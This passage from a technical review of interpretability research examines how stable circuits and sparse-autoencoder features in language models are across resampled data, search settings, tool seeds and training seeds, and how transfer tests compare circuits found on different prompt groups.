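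Resampling one dataset changes the circuits more than replacing it does, which is odd because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing fresh data. For datasets of equal size, the two should give similar results. The researchers suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise while the general mechanism survives changes in the prompts. But the circuits also differ greatly in quality. On the name task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts, compared with only 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the two experiments may also differ in some other way.

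The high error also limits what the low overlaps can show. A circuit that disagrees with its model on two thirds of the prompts has not captured the behaviour, and failed searches would probably find different circuits. GPT-2 small on the name task is a fairer test, since its bootstrap circuits were wrong on only 11% of prompts. At their overlap of 0.67, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 80 edges.

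### Changing the settings of the search

A circuit also depends on choices that a study may mention only in its methods section. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers kept the data fixed, tried seven combinations of settings, and compared each resulting circuit with the median one. For Greater-Than, the median circuit had 28 edges. The circuit had only 10 edges, and an overlap of 0.086 with the median circuit, when the researchers took the median of the scores instead of their sum and patched in signals from altered prompts instead of average signals. On the name task, the circuit from one combination had an overlap of only 0.071 with the median circuit.

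These numbers are low partly because the circuits differ in size, so they don't necessarily mean that the circuits disagree almost completely. The sizes and the index imply that the 10-edge circuit shared three edges with the 28-edge median circuit. Even if all 10 had been among the 28, the index would have been only 0.36. In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, a 448-edge circuit had an overlap of 0.016 with a seven-edge median circuit, which is the value when the larger circuit contains all seven edges. The overlap of 0.071 does reflect real disagreement, because the two circuits had nine and six edges and shared only one.

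Accuracy does not help to choose between the settings. Six of the seven Greater-Than circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, including the two that shared three edges. Separate experiments are needed to determine whether such circuits perform the same computation through different edges.

The circuits found in GPT-2 small provide some evidence of a stable core. The researchers collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task by varying the data and the settings together. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and about half of those appeared in at least 10%. The edge from the layer 10 MLP block to the output appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, and the edge from head 9.9 to the output appeared in 84%. The Jaccard index gives these two edges no more weight than a rarely chosen one. The researchers acknowledge that a measure weighted by importance might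 show a stable core surrounded by edges that vary.

They also altered prompts by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of each word, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The selected edges changed with the strength, and agreement between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. This differs from sampling noise because changing the strength changes what the analysis measures, and different components may matter for small and large disturbances. Two studies of refits would need to use the same kind and strength of alteration for their circuits to be comparable.

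### Unstable and non-identifiable

The researchers propose calling a circuit stable only if its average pairwise Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They describe this threshold as tentative and want the field to discuss it. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only the one with the single-edge circuit passes.

They also note that every circuit in the study came from EAP or one of its variants, though they argue that any method that averages scores and then applies a cutoff will have a similar problem. They add that they computed exact scores only for GPT-2 small, and that all three tasks follow simple rules, so results might differ on open-ended text.

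They also distinguish instability from the non-identifiability of the XOR networks. A circuit is unstable if it changes when a researcher repeats the search with slightly different data or settings. More data or a better approximation might fix instability, but non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes formed separate clusters, which would happen if the search switched between a few equally good circuits. A few edges near the cutoff could also produce this pattern.

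A stable result also doesn't prove that the circuit is unique. A search that always breaks ties the same way would return the same one of the 85 perfect XOR circuits every time. It would score 1 on any stability test, even though the other 84 circuits fit the evidence equally well. Refits can still be compared if the search makes the same choice in both networks, but the result doesn't support a claim that the network uses only this circuit.

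### Voting over random subsets

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, respond to the instability by building it into the search. Their method works with any existing way of finding circuits:

1. Go through the dataset and delete each example with a fixed probability p.
2. Search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
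4. Include a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 95%, and exclude it if the share of votes against it is. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

Random deletion makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Suppose someone replaces one example in the dataset. A run deletes that example with probability p, and in those runs the replacement makes no difference. After r changes, a share pʳ of the runs still come out as before, so a component's share of the votes can move by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least ½. Solving for r gives the number of changes that the result can withstand:

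r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The image classifier analysis used 50 images per class, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image.

The paper's theorem claims that an included component will stay included, but the proof guarantees only that it will keep a majority of the votes. With the settings for images, a component with 96% of the votes could fall to 56% after one replacement. That is still a majority but is below the 95% threshold, so a new run would abstain and drop the component from the circuit.

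For GPT-2 small, the researchers used 100 prompts per task and obtained guarantees against 8 to 59 changes to the prompt set. They deleted 95% or 99% of the prompts in each run, leaving about five or about one. At 99%, more than a third of the runs would have no prompts left, so the vote also depends on what the search does with an empty dataset. The guarantee can cover as many as 59 changes because each run keeps so few prompts that more than half the runs would include none of the changed ones.

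The resulting circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on the name task and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. In the image classifier ResNet-101, a certified circuit for digital watches kept units that respond to watch faces and abstained on many that respond to hands and wrists. Including every unit with more than half the votes also improved on a single search, but by less than the stricter threshold did. With stored scores, 1,000 repetitions took about 2.4 times as long as one search.

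On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the circuits classified 94% of images correctly, compared with 7% for the full network. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so removing units that favour other classes could raise its score. A circuit that correctly classifies images the full network gets wrong may be useful, but it does not reproduce what the network does with those images.

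Anani and colleagues also report that their circuits are stable across random seeds. They ran the procedure 40 times on each of 100 image classes and compared the circuits in pairs. The overlap, calculated in the same way as the Jaccard index, averaged 0.973 and stayed above 0.95 even for the 10 least stable classes. The classifier and the images stayed the same, and each seed changed only which images were deleted. This makes it a sampling seed in this report's terms, and a narrow one, because every result already pools 1,000 random subsets of the same 50 images. The high overlap shows that 1,000 subsets are enough for the vote to produce nearly the same circuit each time.

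It is therefore not comparable with the 0.561, which came from changing the dataset itself. A direct comparison would run the certified search on each of 100 bootstrap datasets. The nearest test in the paper repeated the search on other collections of images of the same objects. Certified circuits generally overlapped more across collections than ordinary ones did, though results varied widely between classes on one collection, ImageNet-O. Voting seems to leave a more reproducible core, but it doesn't determine whether the components on which it abstains belong in the circuit.

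### Training a sparse autoencoder again

The results of a circuit search vary with the prompts and settings. Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation, the tool seed, because each autoencoder is itself a network trained from random starting weights. Researchers can isolate the seed's effect by training every autoencoder on the same text in the same order.

Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector is the direction the feature adds when the tool rebuilds the model's activity. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each,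 so matched vectors could differ in direction by up to about 45 degrees.

The least stable dictionary was the one for Llama 3 8B, where 30% of the 131,000 features were shared. In the dictionary for the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. The researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

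Features without a partner can still be meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic check rated this description at 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the other autoencoder might have concluded that the model has no feature for such citations.

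The design of the tool also affects agreement. Dictionaries agreed less when they were larger or allowed more features to be active at once, and longer training improved agreement. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common, but they used smaller dictionaries and a different method of keeping most features inactive. Whether an audit finds a feature in a model therefore depends partly on these choices.

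### Unstable features in a stable subspace

To measure how often individual features reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the tool seed. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, which the researchers called stable, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, which they called unstable.

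This looks much better than the 30% for Llama 3 8B, but the model and dictionary are smaller. The rule is also easier to satisfy because it ignores the encoder vector and lets two features match the same partner. Requiring one-to-one pairs gave almost the same matches.

To see whether unstable features matter, they switched off groups of stable and unstable features and compared the effects. Unstable features are active at only 0.18% of positions in the text, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the test switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Switching off the unstable group still affected the accuracy of the rebuilt activity and GPT-2's predictions of the next token much less. The two groups also tend to respond to different things. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tor", while stable ones respond to things like the phrase "no longer" or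 words for oneself or others. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

An unstable feature might be an accident of one training run, or it might be one of several ways to describe something that every run finds. The second could happen with a plane, for example. A dictionary can describe a plane perfectly with three arrows from the centre at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, because every point in the plane is a sum of positive amounts of at most two of them. A dictionary with arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees can do the same. Each arrow in one dictionary is at least 60 degrees from every arrow in the other, so their similarity is at most 0.5. By the 0.7 rule, the two dictionaries share no features, although they describe the same plane.

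Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data built from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, and the researchers trained autoencoders on these points from several seeds. The 80 unrelated features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true ones. Those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched poorly. The autoencoders learned features in a similar region across seeds, but they did not recover the 20 separate features there.

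GPT-2 shows a similar but less clear pattern. The decoder vectors of unstable features effectively fill 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. This is far from a plane, and even an arbitrary subspace of that size would capture a good part of any set of vectors. Comparing seeds gives stronger evidence, because the main directions among one dictionary's unstable features also described the unstable features of other dictionaries well. The researchers acknowledge that this shows a possible cause of instability and does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

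More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Changing the design has a larger effect but usually has a drawback, as these results for GPT-2 show. Explained variance measures how well the tool rebuilds the model's activity.

| Design | Average active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
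| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The researchers avoided most of this trade-off by combining features from several autoencoders. They removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activity about as well as a standard TopK dictionary and had fewer unstable features. The approach resembles the voting in *Certified Circuits*, but it requires training several autoencoders first.

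Retraining the autoencoders with different seeds can also expose findings that reflect little about the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, but the share of features that reappeared across seeds collapsed. A plausible description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it, and its reappearance under other autoencoder seeds is better evidence. Studies that compare features between separately trained models need this check as a baseline, because they change the autoencoder seed and the model's training seed together unless they deliberately hold one fixed.

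Researchers build some newer circuits from cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what the MLP blocks compute, with features that can contribute to every later layer. These circuits are subject to both kinds of noise, because they can vary with the prompt under study and with the training of the transcoder. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists their sensitivity to the experimental set-up as an open question. It estimates that training one set of transcoders for Google's Gemma-2-9B takes about 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, a test with five tool seeds would take about 19,000 hours.

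## Testing whether different circuits do different work

Two of the Greater-Than circuits that Méloux and colleagues found shared only three edges but matched the full model about equally well. Neither equal accuracy nor a low Jaccard index shows whether two circuits do the same thing. Equally accurate circuits may succeed on different prompts or by different routes. A transfer test gives better evidence by running a circuit found with one group of inputs on another group.

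### Running a circuit on another group's inputs

Suppose the prompts for a task fall into groups A and B. The test has three steps:

1. Search for one circuit using prompts from A and another using prompts from B.
2. Run each circuit on new prompts from both groups. Every connection outside the circuit carries its activity from an altered prompt.
3. For each group, compare the scores of the two circuits.

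With invented scores, the result might look like this.

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found with A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Circuit found with B | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The test compares circuits within each column, because one group's prompts may be harder for any circuit. The circuit from A transfers to B, where it scores almost as well as B's own, but the circuit from B does not transfer to A, because it scores 0.30 lower there than A's own.

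If both circuits transfer, either one is enough for either group, and the edges that differ between them have little effect on the score. This is evidence, but not proof, that the mechanism is not input-specific, because both circuits could contain the same two mechanisms, each handling some of the prompts.

One-way transfer, as in the table, is harder to interpret. The mechanism for A may include the one for B, or the two may be different but share some parts. The circuit from A may also just keep more of the network.

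If neither circuit transfers to the other group, the two groups probably use different mechanisms. This inference holds only if each circuit works well on its own group and two circuits found in the same group with different sampling seeds transfer to each other. Otherwise, the circuits may fail to transfer because of how the search found them.

### Copying common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this test to a task in which only the frequency of the words changes. Each prompt has five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. If a prompt starts with "river table music window garden paper" and ends with "river table music window garden", the model should continue with "paper".

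The researchers counted how often each token occurs in the training text of the Pythia models. They formed four frequency bands, with midpoints from about 2.4 to 100 occurrences per million tokens. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency. The study used three separate samples of prompts per condition and five models, which produced 75 circuits.

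The search method, ACDC, patches the edges one at a time and permanently drops an edge if the output stays within a set distance of the full model's. Here, random words from the same band replaced the second copy of the first five words in the altered prompt.

| Pythia model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy, rare-word circuits on common words | Accuracy, common-word circuits on rare words |
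|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band. The confidence interval for this gap excludes zero in every model, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. But most of the structural variation is also present within a band. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits, yet those circuits worked about equally well on one another's prompts.

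Circuits also transfer well between bands on average. In Pythia 1.4B, they were right on 88% of prompts from their own band and 86% of those from other bands. The researchers call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialized but perform similarly on every band.

Accuracy depended on the direction of transfer, which the average does not show. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two common-word bands were right on 71.7% of rare-word prompts, while rare-word circuits were right on 92.1% of common-word prompts. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits kept 3.2% of the model's edges and those for the most common words kept 2.5%. A smaller replication on verb agreement supports this explanation, because rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and the difference reversed in four of the five models.

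### What the circuits share

To find a common mechanism, the researchers counted how many of the five conditions selected each edge. The edges selected in all five recovered between 13.7% and 71.4% of full circuit accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Adding the edges selected in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. The researchers left Pythia 70M out of that estimate because it solved only 30% to 67% of the prompts. As in *Certified Circuits*, a majority vote described the shared mechanism better than any single search.

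They also added the edges that they classed as specific to one band to the strict core, and compared the gain on that band with the gain on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

In Pythia 1.4B, the edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the other bands, an efficiency of 97%. The same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%.

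The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but in every model the gain on the home band equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The calculation therefore seems to add every circuit edge outside the core. If so, the result shows that whole circuits transfer well, which is weaker than showing that the edges unique to one band help on other bands.

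A small advantage on the home band remained in every model, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The cause of the remaining advantage is still uncertain. The researchers think it comes from the way they patch edges, because it disappeared when they set the removed signals to zero. However, zeroing left the larger models with almost no accuracy to compare. When they used average signals instead, the gap grew to about 7 points in the 410M and 1B models, although it was not statistically significant.

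In another experiment, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In models larger than 70M parameters, the model gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. The copying worked best at late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia 1.4B. The model may have mostly computed the answer by then, so the result is stronger evidence that the bands represent the answer in the same way than that they compute it in the same way.

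Word frequency did affect when the prediction settled, which was after 78% to 90% of the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common words. A circuit is only a list of edges, so it does not show this difference.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A transfer score also depends on which connections the researcher keeps when running the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. If a head sends its output to 40 later components and the search selected one of those connections, source-level evaluation keeps all 40.

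In Pythia 1.4B, the core of edges common to all five conditions produced the correct answer on about 12% of prompts when evaluated at the edge level. Evaluating the same core at the source level raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model.

Many published circuits have only source-level scores. Wang and colleagues' 87% is one example, because their test left every connection among the 26 heads intact. A source-level score can show that a set of heads is enough for a task. In a transfer test, though, a circuit could succeed on new inputs by using connections that the search did not select.

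### A test with two known routes

Broad transfer would mean little if the method could not detect different mechanisms, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task in which the first token sets the rule. Under one rule, the network finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a table it memorized during training.

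Before the search for circuits, each network had to pass a test of whether copying and memorization used different parts of it. Switching off the attention heads after the first layer had to damage copying but leave the memorized answers intact, and switching off the MLP blocks in those layers had to do the reverse. Six networks passed.

In these six, circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211. When these were swapped between rules, transfer efficiency was slightly below zero and accuracy fell to 58%. Guessing would give about 50%, because the test scores each rule's answer against the other's.

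The method can therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms. The difference here is about as large as possible, since attention performs the computation under one rule and MLP blocks perform it under the other. This result doesn't show that the method could distinguish two similar routes through a language model's attention heads.

### Changing the structure of the prompt

Changing word frequency does not alter the form of the prompt. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes, building 32 variants of four tasks by altering the syntax, complexity or subject matter. The name task, for example, had versions with two and three people. In entity binding, the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. Variants of this task include questions about the first through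 eighth object in a list. The other tasks were addition and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated pattern.

They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do reliably. They measured faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every circuit component patched. If the full model scores 3, the empty one −1 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. A transfer failed if the visiting circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than a margin for noise.

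| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way.

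Some circuits transferred poorly. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for positions further apart overlapped less and transferred less well.

Across all pairs, however, overlap poorly predicted transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions had a lower median, 0.45.

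Rai and colleagues compared circuits that each contained the top 5% of the model's edges, so circuit size can't explain the one-way results here, though it may in the copying study. The search may still explain some of them, because the noise margin came from resampling the test prompts and didn't include variation from repeating the search with other prompts. Some of the smaller failures might therefore also occur between two circuits for the same variant.

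### Circuits that mix two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also tested whether one circuit can contain two mechanisms. They used an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts to search for a circuit in Llama-3.1.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

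The addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit each fail on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

The same problem can affect transfer tests, whose results depend on how the researcher divides the inputs. If groups A and B both contain two kinds of prompts that use different mechanisms, each group's circuit may include both mechanisms and transfer perfectly. If only A is mixed, A's circuit may work on B while B's circuit fails on part of A.

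To derive the groups from the model itself, Rai and colleagues recorded which edges had high effect scores on each prompt, clustered prompts with similar patterns, and searched for a circuit in each cluster. The clusters separated the variants well in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the name task, every prompt fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, and for entity binding 87% to 99% did, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than a random split.

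*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the name task in GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits grouped into families by prompt template, including the order of the names. A head could keep its general role across templates while carrying different internal signals. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they did not test whether one family's circuit works on another family's prompts, so the families might differ more in structure than in function.

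Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found similar families among addition problems. Sun divided the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, then ranked all the edges in Gemma-2-2B by importance for each type. Types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 formed about five families. One family contained problems with a longer first number, and another contained problems with a longer second number. Reversing the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 points, so the model evidently does not treat the two orders alike. However, the number of families depends on the cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.4 produced only one.

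### When one circuit builds on another

One-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes another. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) describe a case where this seems likely. They trained small transformers on questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" The network has to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then find Drew's crush. In the main experiments, 5% of the training questions had wrong answers, which the network could only memorize.

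The researchers compared the circuit for memorized wrong answers (the memorization circuit) with the circuit for correct answers to new questions (the general circuit). Of the network's connections, 18.1% were in both circuits, 18.9% only in the memorization circuit and 0.9% only in the general circuit. The memorization circuit therefore contains about 95% of the general circuit. The Jaccard index, which is 0.48, doesn't show that one circuit mostly contains the other because it treats both circuits symmetrically.

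Overlap alone could mean that the same parts carry out two unrelated calculations, so Du and colleagues also removed information about the intermediate person, such as Drew, from the residual stream. This damaged memorized answers too, although a network that had stored Adam's wrong answer directly would not need the intermediate person.

In a second task, four-digit addition, the network still computed the right sum before giving a memorized wrong one. Reading the residual stream directly at the third of four layers gave the correct first digit for about half the corrupted examples and the memorized digit for about a tenth. At the last layer, almost every reading gave the memorized digit. A circuit for the wrong answers thus includes both general arithmetic and a late change to its result.

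### Circuits from different analysis choices

Circuits can vary with the analysis as well as the inputs. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analysis while keeping the model, GPT-2 small, and the name task fixed. Mahale combined different choices of settings such as the search objective, the edge-patching method, the evaluation measure and the size threshold, using only options from published software. The study planned 18,480 combinations, but one search objective crashed, leaving 15,840. Only 7,561 of these produced a circuit.

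The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Mahale also turned each circuit into a short standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, and 73% of pairs gave different statements. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers. Differences in circuit size explain part of this disagreement, but when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed.

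If the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, they should tend to get the same prompts right and wrong. Cohen's kappa measures this after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two circuits are each right on 80 of 100 prompts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 prompts and both wrong on about 4, so they will agree on about 68. Kappa is then 0 if the observed agreement is 68%, 0.5 if it is 84%, and 1 if it is 100%.

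Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than their overall accuracies would produce by chance (kappa = 0.0146). Mahale presents this as an answer to phantom specialization and concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That conclusion is too strong for many of the circuits. About a third have only ten edges, and the smallest ones chose the correct one of two names about 51% of the time, close to chance. Two circuits that fail to do the task will make unrelated mistakes whatever the full network does. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95%, so weak circuits cannot fully explain the low agreement.

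The choice of test prompts could be a more serious problem. The seed in this study is a sampling seed, and Mahale doesn't say whether the calculation compares only circuits tested on the same prompts. Verdicts on different prompts would be unrelated even for identical circuits, so including such pairs would pull kappa towards zero.

At equal sizes, the circuits' statements disagreed on 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so Mahale explicitly does not claim that the circuits are no better than random ones. Mahale also does not attribute the disagreement to random seeds, which had almost no effect on it, and makes no claim about larger models or other tasks. Mahale has published a plan to replicate the study on Pythia 160M but had not run the replication when the paper appeared in August 2026.

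### Whether the studies conflict

The two transfer studies agree on copying. All nine of Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion pairs transferred in both directions, on a task similar to the one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Transfer failed mainly in entity binding and the name task, where a variant can change what the model has to do. For example, finding the eighth object in a list may take different steps from finding the first, whereas copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, at least in principle.

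The studies also differ in that Rai and colleagues judge each direction separately, while the case for phantom specialization rests largely on averages over bands. By Rai and colleagues' standard, the drop to 71.7% in Pythia 1.4B might well count as one-way transfer.

The results could also depend on the search method. On the copying task, EAP-IG circuits as small as ACDC's recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in models with 160M or more parameters. Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG for their transfer counts, although with other tasks and a different score. An incomplete circuit can fail on new inputs because it is missing edges, even if the full model uses one mechanism for both groups.

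*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says that searches find interchangeable circuits and Mahale says they don't, but their evidence covers different sets of circuits. The copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* came from one method with nearly fixed settings, and almost all kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale included circuits found with very different settings, and many that barely worked.

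The copying study also reports that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of individual prompts in models from 160M up. Their average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, and unrelated mistakes at those accuracies would produce agreement of about 79% to 92%, so the reported agreement is not strong evidence that the circuits are interchangeable. The circuits may have equal accuracy without making the same mistakes, much as Mahale found for names. Computing kappa for accurate circuits on identical prompts, and comparing it with kappa for repeated searches at the same settings, would help to resolve this.

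A claim about which inputs a circuit handles in one model has to be tested on those inputs. Good transfer between common and rare words is only weak evidence that the circuit handles a new sentence structure, and low overlap between circuits is not enough to show that the model uses a second mechanism.

Transfer tests can't compare refits in the same way, because edge labels don't correspond between networks. Researchers can instead repeat the whole test in each refit and compare the conclusions. The networks with two known routes are a small example. The researchers trained ten that differed only in the training seed. Six learned both rules and passed the check for separate routes, and three did not learn both rules well enough. The remaining network learned both but separated them less cleanly than the six and failed the check, even though the task was designed to require two routes.

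## Training the same language model again from other seeds

Retraining a language model from another seed takes as much compute as training it the first time. EleutherAI trained each Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens, so comparing nine training seeds takes nine runs of that length at every model size. Trott concedes that most models come without retrained versions or checkpoints (copies saved partway through training).

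Researchers who want to train a model many times therefore use small models. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 networks, but the largest has only 124 million weights. They say their budget influenced the sizes they chose.

### Few neurons recur

Some of the earliest evidence from language models concerns neurons, the hidden units of the MLP blocks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models, trained from different seeds. For a given neuron, they searched each of the other four models of the same size for the neuron whose activity correlated best with it over 100 million tokens, as Li and colleagues had done with image classifiers.

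The best of tens of thousands of correlations may be fairly high by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the activity of the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average best match − average best match after mixing

If a neuron's correlations with its best matches average 0.80, and those with its matches after mixing average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1.2% of neurons met this threshold, compared with 1.3% in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The share may fall as models grow, but the researchers left that question open.

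In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five GPT-2 small models trained from different seeds, three quarters of the way through training. They found that 11.3% of neurons counted as having a close counterpart at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. They acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold.

Many of the neurons that do recur have an obvious role. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons that each respond to a particular letter, covering 18 of the 26 letters. Others respond when the previous token contains a comma, or when the text is about medicine.

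Five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds distributed two kinds of neurons across their layers in much the same way, although few of their individual neurons matched. In all five, neurons that raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years, became more common after the middle layers. Near the very end, neurons that lower the scores of such sets became much more common instead.

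Nandan and colleagues report that universal neurons also matter more to the model's predictions. Switching them all off changed the predictions substantially, while switching off all the other neurons changed them very little. This is surprising because the other neurons make up about 94% of the total, so removing them should eliminate most of what the MLP blocks compute. The result needs an independent check, preferably one that removes equal numbers of both kinds from each layer.

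### Matching attention heads

Bali and colleagues made a similar comparison for attention heads, using many more refits. They varied the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether the network had MLP blocks, and which of two training methods it used. This gave 24 configurations, each with 50 refits. They also included two versions of GPT-2 small, with five refits each, for a total of 26 configurations.

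They compared heads by their attention patterns. A pattern is a table that gives, for each token in a prompt, the share of attention that the head puts on that token and on each earlier one. The researchers chose one refit as the anchor and scored each of its heads in four steps:

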